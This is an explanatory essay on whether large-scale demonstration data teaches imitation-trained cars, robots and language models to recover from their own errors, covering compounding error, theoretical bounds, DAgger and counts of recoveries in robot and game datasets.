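# Does large-scale demonstration data teach models to recover from their own errors?

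## What recovery from one's own errors means and why imitation may not teach it

Imitation learning trains a neural network on records of what people, or a program that already performs the task well, did in each situation. The network learns to predict their actions. Engineers have used this method to steer cars since the late 1980s, and it is now a large part of the training of robots and language models.

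The best-known weakness of imitation learning is that competent demonstrators make few mistakes, so the network sees few examples of how to recover from them. It then has to act in situations its own errors have created. One hope is that a very large and varied set of demonstrations removes this weakness without special effort, because people make and correct mistakes all the time.

### A car that drifts out of its lane

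Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, trained a steering network on recordings of people driving. People mostly stay well placed in their lane, so the recordings rarely show the road from the lane's edge. The researchers then had the network steer a simulated car that started slightly out of position, and checked whether it settled where a human driver would. It did so in 5 of 24 trials. Two other networks were trained in simulators, where their own steering determined the next camera image, and both passed all 24. Yet the first network was the most accurate of the three at predicting human drivers' paths on 1,500 recordings held back from training. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, describe the same failure on a real car, which drifted until it straddled the lane boundary.

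The failing network came from behavioural cloning, which is supervised training to predict the action a demonstrator took in each situation. The trained network is a policy, meaning a rule that chooses the next action from what has happened so far. A good clone predicts well while somebody else drives, but once it drives the car itself, its actions affect which images it receives next. If it steers slightly too far to the right, the next image shows the car a few centimetres nearer the edge. Images like that are a little rarer in the recordings, so the next prediction is a little worse. Some seconds later, the car is in a position where the network has seen almost no examples of a driver steering back.

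Covariate shift is the difference between the situations in the training data and those the model reaches by its own actions. In compounding error, one mistake leads to an unfamiliar situation, where further mistakes are more likely. The simulated car trained by cloning in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) makes 20 decisions a second, or 1,200 in a one-minute drive, and any of them can start this process. In the worst case, total error grows with the square of the number of decisions.

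Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues had already described this problem in 2016. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, they wrote that data from the human driver alone was "not sufficient" because the car would slowly drift off the road. They kept only recordings in which the driver was staying in a lane, and they created the examples of recovery themselves rather than collecting them from drivers. Cameras to the left and right of the central one recorded the road as it would appear from an off-centre car, and software shifted and rotated the images further. They gave each altered image a steering label that would bring the car back into place within two seconds.

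### Language models are in the same position

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of mostly human text, which amounts to behavioural cloning with writers as the demonstrators. Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In both stages, the model usually predicts each token from text that someone else wrote. When the model writes, each token it produces becomes part of the input to the next prediction, just as each turn of the wheel changes the next camera image.

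*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) analyses text generation as imitation learning and finds that this mismatch makes errors accumulate. It also finds that perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts given text, does not capture this accumulation. Similarly, the cloned driver predicted well on recordings but behaved poorly when in control.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model acts, a program or a person scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to better scores more likely. The model therefore practises in situations it brought about, including those that follow its own mistakes.

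Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of words, and asked for a running total as new words arrived turn by turn. They then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100, which fell as the share of errors rose. Carried-over errors cannot explain this, because a turn counted as correct whenever the model updated the previous total properly, even if that total was wrong. Larger models also showed the effect, but "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, largely avoided it. The difficulty of each step matters too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could still keep a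 counter that only goes up by one under conditions where they failed to keep the running total.

Factual writing shows a related pattern. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared claims that follow a fabricated claim with claims that follow a supported one. Claims following a fabrication were 1.08 times as likely to be fabricated themselves in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in a model with 8 billion parameters. Over the same range, fabrication after a supported claim fell from 74% to 29%, which implies that fabrication after a fabricated claim also fell, from about 80% to about 50%. On these figures, larger models fabricate less in both cases, but an earlier fabrication increases their risk of another by more.

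### Recovery, correction and noticing

Without recovery, even rare errors make long tasks likely to fail. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never repairs a mistake, it completes *t* steps with probability *p*<sup>*t*</sup>. At 99% per step, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps, and the chance drops below one half at about 69 steps. At 99.9%, the chance drops below one half at about 693 steps. A model can complete longer tasks either by making fewer mistakes or by repairing the ones it makes. More data may well reduce mistakes without teaching the model to repair them, so a rising success rate on long tasks is weak evidence that it has learned to recover.

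Recovery means returning from a mistake to a situation from which the task can still be completed. In robotics, this is often a familiar earlier state. Roboticists distinguish recovery from correction, which fixes a mistake by completing the failed step properly. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) worked with robot arms that put a T-shirt on a hanger. If the collar slips, lifting the hanger clear and returning to a position above the shirt is recovery, while working the collar on from the awkward position is correction. They argue that recovery is usually easier to learn because the robot can return to any of many starting positions, while only a few final positions count as success.

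Backtracking means abandoning a line of reasoning or action and resuming from an earlier point, as when someone solving a puzzle takes back the last three moves. A robot can leave a bad position behind, but a language model's wrong tokens ordinarily stay in its input, so the model has to recover with them still there. Intrinsic self-correction is narrower. It means that a language model improves its own answer with no outside feedback on whether the answer was right. Fixing a program that crashed when the model ran it does not count, because the crash is outside feedback.

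Noticing an error is a separate ability from repairing it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, built sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with false claims. They did this even though ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could identify 87%. The small models that Wu and colleagues trained did flag mistakes, but then often wrote the same wrong step again.

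### What a larger record might supply

The clearest statement of the case for scale comes from robotics. *π0* (2024) introduced a vision-language-action model, a robot policy built on a pretrained image-and-text model and trained to output robot actions. The paper argues that high-quality demonstrations rarely contain mistakes and so cannot teach a robot to recover from them. The model was therefore pretrained on a broad, lower-quality dataset, intended to supply a "repertoire of recoveries and corrections", and then fine-tuned on carefully chosen demonstrations to make the robot efficient. The paper offers this as an intuition. It is a reasonable one, since ordinary behavior includes recoveries, as when drivers drift and steer back, robot operators drop things and pick them up again, and programmers post broken code followed by the fix.

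Large-scale data could also help even if it contains no recorded recoveries. If it comes from enough drivers on enough roads, some of them habitually drive near the edge, so the data includes the view from there. Kieto's simulated car fits this account. Its training data was about 3.3 hours of driving by an autopilot, with no examples made to teach recovery, but each recording started up to 3 degrees off the proper heading and up to 25 centimetres off centre. The resulting policy drove for hours on empty roads without a collision and came back from large deviations. Kieto reports these recoveries as observations and does not claim that they are systematic. The policy also received the positions of points along the lane's centre relative to the car, which made deviations easier to detect than from camera images alone.

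However, the recorded errors are human ones, and a language model's mistakes are not simply copies of them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that training objectives would produce errors even if the training data contained none. When a model errs in ways that no writer did, examples of writers correcting themselves may not help it much.

Selection removes still more errors and recoveries from the data. Hu and colleagues describe robot demonstrations as biased towards clean, successful runs, and Bojarski and colleagues filtered their lane-keeping footage for such runs. Writers also remove the false starts from much of the text they publish.

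Errors that survive selection may still teach the wrong lesson, because an error is not always followed by a repair. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) found that models trained partly on ungrammatical sentences learned what it calls a "mode switch", continuing a correct opening correctly and a flawed one with more mistakes. This is sound prediction, since careless text tends to stay careless. However, flawed training data also helped the models complete a flawed opening correctly when the sampling settings favoured the most probable next token, which gives some support to the view that demonstrations can teach recovery. In robotics, *π0.7* (2026) works around the problem by also training on failed runs, having people label the segments that contain mistakes, and instructing the robot at run time to work without mistakes.

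The claim that more data alone will not fix the shortcomings of cloning is a hypothesis that experiments can check, though some researchers consider the matter closed. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, write that these shortcomings "do not disappear merely from collecting more data". They base this statement on earlier work, and make it in the introduction to a paper that proposes a rival method.

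### Three tests

"Does large-scale data teach recovery?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

1. **Is recovery in the data?** An audit can answer this by counting the episodes in which a demonstrator goes wrong and then returns.
2. **Does the model learn it?** An experimenter can place the model in a situation like those from which demonstrators recovered, say at the lane's edge or partway through a flawed calculation, and see what it does.
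3. **Does the model use it on its own errors?** Here the model has to run unaided, make its own mistakes and get out of them.

Wu and colleagues deliberately put mistakes and their repairs into the training data. Their models learned to fix mistakes of that kind but did much worse on mistakes that arose naturally in the models' own work. It therefore matters a great deal whether data is on-policy, meaning the model being trained generated it, or off-policy, meaning it came from any other source. Ordinary demonstrations are off-policy, no matter how many there are.

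### Why the answer matters for safety

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced AI system trained only to imitate people would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of one, and training pushes towards good imitation. They suggest that regulators treat such systems differently from reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which are trained to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible.

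The plan is much less appealing if recovery requires optimising for a reward. Developers want agents that can finish long tasks. If pure imitators cannot recover from their own mistakes, developers will add reinforcement learning, and the argument will no longer apply to the systems people use. Compounding error also casts doubt on the premise that an advanced imitator imitates well, since an imitator far from its training data may stop behaving as its demonstrators would. This is more likely to make it incompetent than power-seeking, so it does not refute the main argument, but it weakens any assurance that the system will act like a person in unusual circumstances.

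*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises a related objection. People's brains change as they learn on the job. A trained network with fixed weights would have to reproduce the effects of that learning without any such change, which the essay considers impossible. One reader replied in the comments that a model can write notes to itself, and that reinforcement learning could strengthen the habit. This may let a model keep learning, but it relies partly on reinforcement learning rather than on imitation alone.

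Some alternatives to ordinary cloning still use imitation rather than reward. The two successful networks of Goff and colleagues trained on their own driving. At each moment, they copied an action supplied by a second model, which had access to where the car should end up a few seconds later. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and Hutter (2021) studied an imitator that can ask its demonstrator for help when it is unsure. They proved a limit on how likely such an imitator is to cause an event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, and showed that its requests for help rapidly become rarer. Both methods need a source of good actions for the situations the imitator gets into. Such a source is easy to provide for a lane-keeping system, but it may be hard to find anyone who knows the right next step for a language model partway through a long and original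 piece of work.

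## What theory says about errors, recovery and the amount of data

Suppose a task takes *T* steps and a cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε when tested on situations the demonstrator reached. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the policy would make about ε*T* mistakes per run. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the number of mistakes can instead grow with ε*T*², because the first mistake may come at any step and, in the worst case, every later action is wrong too.

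With ε at 0.1% and *T* at 100, harmless mistakes would average 0.1 per run, while the bound allows 10. Real problems can come close to the bound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes a formula for one sequence-prediction problem that gives about 4.7 mistakes at these values. In the standard analysis, ε falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. But doubling the length of the task quadruples the worst-case number of mistakes, so keeping that number steady takes about four times as many demonstrations. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the same quadratic growth for a language model trained on text that another model wrote.

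### Training on the learner's own situations

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It begins with ordinary cloning. The trained policy then runs, sometimes sharing control with the expert, and the expert supplies the action he or she would have taken in each situation that comes up. The policy trains again on the original data plus these labelled situations, and the cycle repeats. The training set thus accumulates situations that the learner's own mistakes produce, each paired with the expert's action for recovering. Robot developers use related methods in which a person takes over when the robot goes wrong.

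With DAgger, the extra cost is of order *uT*ε, where ε is the error rate in the learner's own situations and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. *u* is small when errors are easy to recover from. For example, if an expert driver needs five steps to bring a drifting car back, *u* is about 5, however long the drive, but if the car has gone off a bridge, *u* is the number of steps left in the drive, and the bound is again of order ε*T*².

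A small *u* means that an expert could recover, but it is no evidence that a clone can. The guarantee also needs an expert who knows what to do in the situations the learner reaches. *ADWIN* (2026) examined a language-model version of this set-up, in which a teacher model scores text written by a student model. As the student's text went on, it became unfamiliar to the teacher. The teacher's predictions grew less certain, and more and more runs contained a token outside its top choices.

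### A two-state example

A simple model distinguishes making fewer errors from recovering from them. At each step, an agent that is on track goes off track with probability *e*, and one that is off track returns with probability *r*. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) proposes testing a model of this kind against the assumption that language models never recover.

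| *e* | *r* | Chance of being on track at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.004% |
| 0.005 | 0 | 0.7% |
| 0.00005 | 0 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 95% |

When *r*, the chance of recovering at each step, is zero, an agent is on track at step 1,000 only if it has made no errors, and halving the error rate *e* barely helps. When *r* is above zero, the chance of being on track settles at *r*/(*e* + *r*). In this example, raising *r* from zero to 0.2, which means an average of five steps off track per error, improves the chance of being on track at step 1,000 as much as cutting the error rate two-hundredfold. The agent with *r* = 0.2 is no more likely to complete 1,000 steps without an error, but it recovers from the nine or ten errors it typically makes.

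More recordings of smooth, competent work mainly lower *e*. They are likely to raise *r* only if they include the situations the learner ends up in.

The example assumes that errors are reversible. If one slip in ten is permanent, such as a dropped glass or a deleted file with no backup, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a permanent slip is about 38% with *e* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.2. Getting better at repairing the other slips does not improve that chance. The example also assumes that the agent is as likely to return after fifty steps off track as after one. If compounding error works as described, that likelihood should fall as the agent gets further from its training data.

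### Do token errors doom language models?

Yann LeCun (2024) uses the case of *r* = 0 to argue that language models that write one token at a time "are doomed". In his lecture slides, he defines *e* as the probability that any token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *T* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*T*</sup>, which shrinks exponentially with length.

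The algebra is sound, but as Miranda sets out, it assumes that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from them. According to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025), LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

A commenter in the online discussion *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* replies that a model reasoning in writing can put down a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one. The probability of error can therefore fall as the text gets longer. How much this weakens the argument depends on what counts as a correct answer. If a text that contains an error and its correction counts, then *e* covers only uncorrected errors. The formula still holds, but with a smaller *e* whose value is unknown.

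In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute the other two assumptions. They argue that a few "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, account for most of the risk, while errors on the rest become rarer as context builds up. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If 90 tokens in 1,000 matter and each has a 1% risk of error, the chance of getting all 90 right is about 40%, compared with about 0.004% for getting all 1,000 right at the same risk per token.

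However, if key tokens make up a fixed share of the text, the decay is still exponential, only slower. It stops being exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. They call their framework "a synthesis, not a derivation", and their argument is mostly that *e* is small. They also say that text following a wrong key token tends to fit the wrong commitment, making the result fluent but false, which is what a low *r* would look like. Dropping the independence assumption can also make the outlook worse for models, since Sinha and colleagues found that earlier errors made later ones more likely.

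Another response is to change how models generate text. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (Gat, Shaul and colleagues, 2025) introduced a sampling method that revisits a window of recent tokens and can replace them.

The formula's predictions are wrong for any constant *e* near 1%, because language models produce coherent multi-page outputs, whether by recovering from errors or because *e* is much smaller. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that LeCun still maintains that large language models are not the future of AI, partly because he thinks they lack common sense and cannot plan.

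### When cloning avoids the penalty for length

The quadratic bound long served as the standard theoretical case against pure cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning can do much better with the right training objective. They analysed log loss, which penalises a model more heavily the less probability it gave to the demonstrator's action. Language models already train this way. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the clone's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

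8*R* · log(2|Π|/δ) / *n*

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here *n* is the number of demonstrations, *R* is the largest total reward a run can earn, and |Π| is the number of different policies the learner can choose from. The length of the task does not appear.

The proof is based on the first point in a run where the learner and the expert choose different actions. Until then, they pass through the same situations, so the chance of any disagreement during a run is the same whichever of them is in control. Good performance on recordings therefore carries over to the learner's own runs. Longer demonstrations also contain more actions to learn from, and under the theorem's assumptions this offsets the extra opportunities for error.

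The proof assumes that the whole reward may be lost after the first disagreement, although what happens then matters most for recovery. The guarantee comes from making any mistake in a run unlikely, so it would hold even for a policy that could never recover. In terms of the two-state example, Foster and colleagues' result covers only *e*, not *r*.

Their result needs three conditions:

- The learner's network must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly.
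- The total reward must not grow with the length of the task, as when an answer simply counts as right or wrong. If reward builds up at every step, the shortfall grows in proportion to *T*, which is still better than *T*².
- The network must use the same parameters at every step, as the transformers behind language models do.

In the experiments, the expert and the imitator were neural networks with the same architecture, so the first condition held by design. The imitator's shortfall stayed roughly flat as runs got longer for a simulated walking figure and for an Atari game. It rose with length in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, because longer strings need a more complex policy.

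Under these conditions, access to an expert during training does not generally reduce how fast the amount of data needed grows with the length of the task. It can still help in particular cases, and the researchers construct one that involves recovery. The task has two steps. The expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but the second, which can repair a bad first action, is easy to learn. A learner that can query the expert gives up on the first action and learns the repair within a few runs. A learner with only recordings has to master the first action, and it needs more demonstrations the more complex that action is. The researchers call the example somewhat contrived, but it shows that learning to repair mistakes can take far less data than learning to avoid them.

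### Robots and continuous actions

"Until the first disagreement" makes sense for tokens but not for a steering angle, because the learner will differ slightly from the expert at almost every step, for example by steering 3.01 degrees instead of 3.00. For steering, the important question is whether these small differences grow.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the length of a run. In their theorem, the error during a run of *T* steps exceeds the error on the expert's data by a factor of 1.05<sup>*T*</sup>, up to a ceiling. This factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. Errors can grow this way even in systems that would drift back to rest after a disturbance if the agent did nothing.

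The proof uses two possible worlds with different physics, each with an expert whose actions keep that world stable. The learner cannot tell from the recordings which world it is in, and a policy that imitates the expert well in one world destabilises the other. The learner could avoid this risk by doing nothing, but then it would not be imitating the expert.

This result holds for policies that are smooth, have no memory and add either no randomness or the same randomness everywhere. The construction fails without any one of these restrictions, which may help explain why two popular robotics techniques work: action chunking, where the policy commits to several actions at once, and diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise. In simulations of the difficult system, ordinary cloning accumulated large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and adding chunking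 improved it further. If the system itself is unstable, however, changing the algorithm or the type of policy is not enough to prevent large errors.

Better data can also limit the compounding of errors. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain cloning avoids severe compounding when the expert's runs are spread widely enough over the possible situations and the expert keeps the system stable. This is the closest that theory comes to supporting the hope placed in large, varied datasets, but size alone does not meet the theorem's condition. A million recordings that all follow the middle of the road would not be spread widely enough. A follow-up paper, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), studies two remedies, chunking and deliberate exploration during data collection. The exponential growth of errors is also a worst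 case, and it did not appear in the simulated walker that Foster and colleagues used, which has continuous actions.

### Imperfect models and imperfect demonstrators

No network represents human behaviour exactly, so the first of Foster and colleagues' conditions fails in practice. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case and divides a trained model's error into two parts. One comes from limited data and shrinks as the data grows. The other is the gap between the demonstrator and the closest policy the network can represent, multiplied by an amplification factor. For next-token training, and for any other objective that sums a loss over tokens, this factor grows at least in proportion to the length of the text.

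More data does not reduce the second part, but a more capable network does, by narrowing the gap. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the data contains enough information to avoid the amplification, but the method they know of is computationally impractical. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient method can remove the amplification for one simple class of models.

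Demonstrators make mistakes too. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert who takes a mistaken action with probability η at each of *T* steps, and a learner that should perform as well as the expert would without those mistakes. If the learner has only recordings, the number of demonstrations it needs grows in the worst case like 1/(1 − η)<sup>*T*</sup>. At a 1% mistake rate, only about one recording in 23,000 has no mistakes over 1,000 steps. If the learner can instead ask the same unreliable expert what to do in situations the learner itself reaches, the requirement grows only as a power of *T*. In experiments on modular addition and school mathematics problems, the paper's version of this method did much better than cloning when the expert was very noisy, and about as well otherwise.

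This is compatible with the finding that spread-out data helps, because in the robot theorem the expert acts well in every situation recorded. A human slip leads to an unusual situation that is useful to record, but the slip is also a bad action that the clone learns to copy. The exponential penalty probably depends on slips that take the demonstrator off the clean path permanently. If demonstrators usually return to it, their recordings still cover ordinary situations and also show how to get back to them.

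### When a model takes its own actions as evidence

A mistake can also mislead a model about the task it is doing. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. The recordings show the expert opening each box equally often and always finding a prize, but they leave out what the expert knew. A model trained on them picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, because every opened box in its data contained one. The model treats its own action as though an informed expert had chosen it, which the paper calls self-delusion.

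The effect can build up over time. In the paper's second example, an expert who knows which of five slot machines is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine pays out on 75% of plays and the others on 25%. A model that imitates this expert but isn't told which machine is best treats each of its own choices as evidence that the chosen machine is best, which multiplies the odds in that machine's favour by six. A losing play should cut those odds to a third. The two updates together double them, so the model assigns a machine higher odds of being best after losing on it. In one simulated run, the model played a bad machine 19 times out of 20 and won five times.

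The problem arises when something the model cannot observe, called a hidden confounder, influenced the demonstrator's actions. For a language model, this could be the writer's intention or knowledge, and plausibly also the writer's carefulness. A model that treats its own slip as evidence of a careless writer would predict more slips, which would account for the "mode switch" in *Physics of Language Models*. The effect is small when observations reveal the hidden factor, so clear feedback from a user or a program should limit it.

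Ortega and colleagues propose that the model treat its past actions as interventions, learning from their results but not from the fact that it chose them. In the slot machine example, the model drops the sixfold factor and updates only on wins and losses. In the three runs simulated this way, the model explored more and ended up playing mostly the best machine. During training, the model chooses an action, the choice is added to its history, and an expert who knows the hidden factor then reveals what they would have done. The penalty depends on how much probability the model gave to the expert's action.

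This closely resembles DAgger but solves a different problem. DAgger has no advantage if the learner can predict the expert perfectly, whereas self-delusion remains no matter how capable the model is. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence of actions and results would not prevent it, because the recordings would still leave out what the demonstrator knew. Ortega and colleagues described learning to avoid self-delusion from recordings alone as an open problem.

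*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) offers another explanation of why models miss errors in their own text. It analyses how a disturbance spreads through a model's internal calculations as the model generates text, and predicts this blind spot when the disturbance does not die away.

### What has to be measured

None of these results gives the value of *e* or *r* for an actual model, or shows which error states a real dataset covers. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a policy's success in operation depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states it encounters. More data helps only with states that demonstrators reach, and rare states require a lot of it. If a certain kind of skid takes up one recorded step in a million, collecting 100 examples of it takes about 100 million steps, or roughly 1,400 hours of driving at 20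 decisions a second.

Success rates alone cannot separate *e* from *r* either. An agent with *e* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.2 is on track about 95% of the time, and so is one with *e* = 0.001 and *r* = 0.02. The first makes errors more often but recovers in five steps on average, compared with fifty for the second. To tell them apart, researchers need to record when each error begins and how long it lasts, or start the model off track and time its return. The errors must also be the model's own, since *r* may differ for human errors.

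## How often recoveries appear in the demonstrations

Large demonstration datasets contain some recoveries, but not many. Researchers found a recovery in about one in 27 episodes of DROID, a widely used collection of robot recordings. The evidence for Minecraft videos, game-playing agents and web text is less direct, and depends mainly on who was acting and which recordings the developers discarded.

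### Minecraft videos

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained an agent on videos that Minecraft players had posted online. They collected about 270,000 hours and kept about 70,000, which they called "clean". Clean footage came from survival mode, in which players start with nothing and gather what they need, and had no overlays such as channel logos or the player's face. The label did not depend on how well people played.

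To find clean video, the researchers paid workers to sort 8,800 still images by these criteria. They then trained a classifier on the workers' answers and used it to check three frames per second of video. They dropped videos in which fewer than 80% of frames were clean, and cut the rest into clean segments of at least five seconds.

Footage of a player falling into a pit and climbing out passes this filter as easily as footage of a player walking around it. The search terms included "minecraft survival for noobs" and "minecraft survival learning to play", so mistakes should be common. Some recoveries will still be missing or split across segments. Uploaders may have edited out dull failures, and if an overlay appears while a player is walking back to collect lost items, the mistake and the recovery end up in different segments.

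Videos also don't record which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues therefore paid people to play while software logged their keyboard and mouse, and used 1,962 hours of this play to train a second model that infers actions from video. This model uses frames from before and after each action, which makes inferring the action much easier than predicting what a player will do next. It identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly in play held back from training. It may be less accurate during unusual moments such as recoveries, although the researchers say that normal play reaches most of the relevant situations in the game.

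If players recovered from a noticeable mistake just once an hour, the clean footage would contain about 70,000 recoveries. That rate is a guess, because the filter checked how the image looked and which game mode was used, not how people played.

### Gato and the recordings of other agents

Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained a single network called Gato on 604 tasks, including video games, simulated robots and a real robot arm. About 85% of its training sequences came from control tasks, and the rest from text and images. The demonstrators in the simulated tasks were mostly reinforcement learning agents, each trained for its own task. The researchers recorded many of these agents during training, so the raw data included a lot of bad play.

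They then kept only episodes that scored at least 80% of the "expert return", the best average score the agent sustained over a long run of episodes. For the main set of 51 Atari games, they recorded roughly 20,000 episodes per game, but the final dataset has only 63,400 episodes, about 1,240 per game. On these figures, the filter removed more than 90% of episodes.

Keeping only successful episodes can raise the share that contain a recovery. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 100 of 1,000 episodes, repairs it in 40 of them, and fails in the other 60. If developers keep only the successes, they have 940 episodes, 40 of which contain a recovery, so the share rises from 4% to 4.3%. Because the 60 failures are gone, a model trained on the remaining episodes is less likely to learn that mistakes lead to more mistakes.

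A score threshold excludes more recoveries when recovering loses points. If the expert return is 100, an agent that loses 30 points early and then plays perfectly falls below the threshold. Gato's filter therefore probably kept quick recoveries that lost few points and removed slow ones that lost many, along with most of the early flailing.

The effect also varies by task. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, some wrong moves make the puzzle impossible to solve. The filter should remove most runs with such moves and keep those with detours the agent could undo. For the real robot arm, Reed and colleagues kept only runs that ended in success, including untidy ones.

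BabyAI, a set of grid worlds in which an agent follows written instructions, probably contains almost no recoveries. Its demonstrator was a scripted bot that used extra information to find optimal solutions. The researchers collected 100,000 episodes for each level, and the final dataset has 4.61 million episodes over 46 levels, so they discarded practically none. The bot's extra information is also a hidden confounder of the kind that Ortega and colleagues warned about.

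Even when the data contains a recovery, a single training sequence may not include all of it. Gato was trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, while the average Atari episode in its data was about 20,000 tokens long, so a mistake and its repair could easily fall into different sequences. The sequence containing the repair would then show an agent acting well from an awkward position, but not how it got there. That may be enough when the position itself makes clear what needs fixing.

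### Pooled robot data

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories, giving more than a million robot trajectories, or recorded runs, from 22 types of robot. The laboratories gathered their data in different ways and for different purposes, so the collection has no common rule about keeping failures.

People controlled the robots in 34 of the 60 datasets, existing policies did so in 13, scripts did so in 12, and one dataset mixed these methods. The contributors marked 22 datasets as containing suboptimal behaviour, but people controlled the robots in only 7 of those. Most of the 22 therefore show programs behaving poorly rather than people making mistakes and fixing them.

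Suboptimal behaviour does not always include recovery. In one of the 22 datasets, a robot arm with artificial muscles followed random pressure signals and had no task, so it had no errors to recover from. Data like this can still expose a model to unusual situations, but it does not show how to get out of them.

O'Neill and colleagues trained their policies on only 12 of the datasets, and two of those supply about 90% of the episodes. In one, from a project called QT-Opt, a policy controls robot arms that pick objects out of a bin. In the other, Language Table, people steer an arm that pushes blocks around a table. The three datasets marked as containing suboptimal behaviour supply about 2% of the episodes. By episode count, this mixture is much less varied than you would expect from the number of robots and laboratories, although developers can give small datasets more weight in training.

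These markings are a rough guide at best. QT-Opt's data is marked as free of suboptimal behaviour, yet each of its 580,392 episodes has a field for success or failure, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library. This suggests the developers kept failed grasps. The field would not show whether a robot missed an object before succeeding on another try, since that episode would count as a success.

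### Counting recoveries in DROID

DROID, a dataset of 92,233 episodes, was added to the Open X-Embodiment collection after the collection's first release. People used virtual-reality controllers to move a robot arm in kitchens, hallways and other everyday places. In a 1% sample of the episodes, Hu and colleagues found at least one recovery in 3.68% and at least one correction in 16.58%. At least 79% of the sampled episodes contained neither.

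Telling the two apart takes some judgement, and the researchers were arguing for a method that collects more recoveries, so an independent count would be useful. The sample is also small. One per cent of DROID is roughly 900 episodes, so the recovery figure is based on about 34 of them, and with sampling error alone the true share could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 5%.

If the figure holds for the whole dataset, about 3,400 episodes contain a recovery. These episodes cover many objects, rooms and kinds of mistake, so any particular mistake may have only a few examples. Recoveries also make up a smaller share of the recorded time than of the episodes, because an episode counts even if the operator spent only two seconds backing away from a bad grasp.

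The count leaves out how often operators made mistakes. They might have erred in 4% of episodes and nearly always recovered, or erred in 40% and recovered in a tenth of those. A clone would learn very different habits from these two datasets, because recovery nearly always follows a mistake in the first but usually doesn't in the second.

After an error, operators seem to prefer pressing on (a correction) to backing off (a recovery). In DROID, episodes with corrections were about 4.5 times as common as episodes with recoveries. Hu and colleagues saw the same preference in a simulated assembly task when people took over from a struggling robot without being told how to intervene. These people spent three to ten times as long on corrections as on recoveries, and the share of recoveries fell in later rounds. If recovery is easier to learn than correction, as the researchers argue, ordinary human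 data contains too little of the more useful kind of repair.

Newer datasets include failures, but these tend to be separate from the human demonstrations. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) presents 3,718 real-robot episodes. All 600 human demonstrations are labeled "successful", and trained policies produced all 2,288 failures. Each label covers a whole episode, so the labels cannot distinguish a smooth demonstration from one in which the operator dropped an object and picked it up again. A run that ends in failure shows mistakes that policies actually make, but not how to recover from them.

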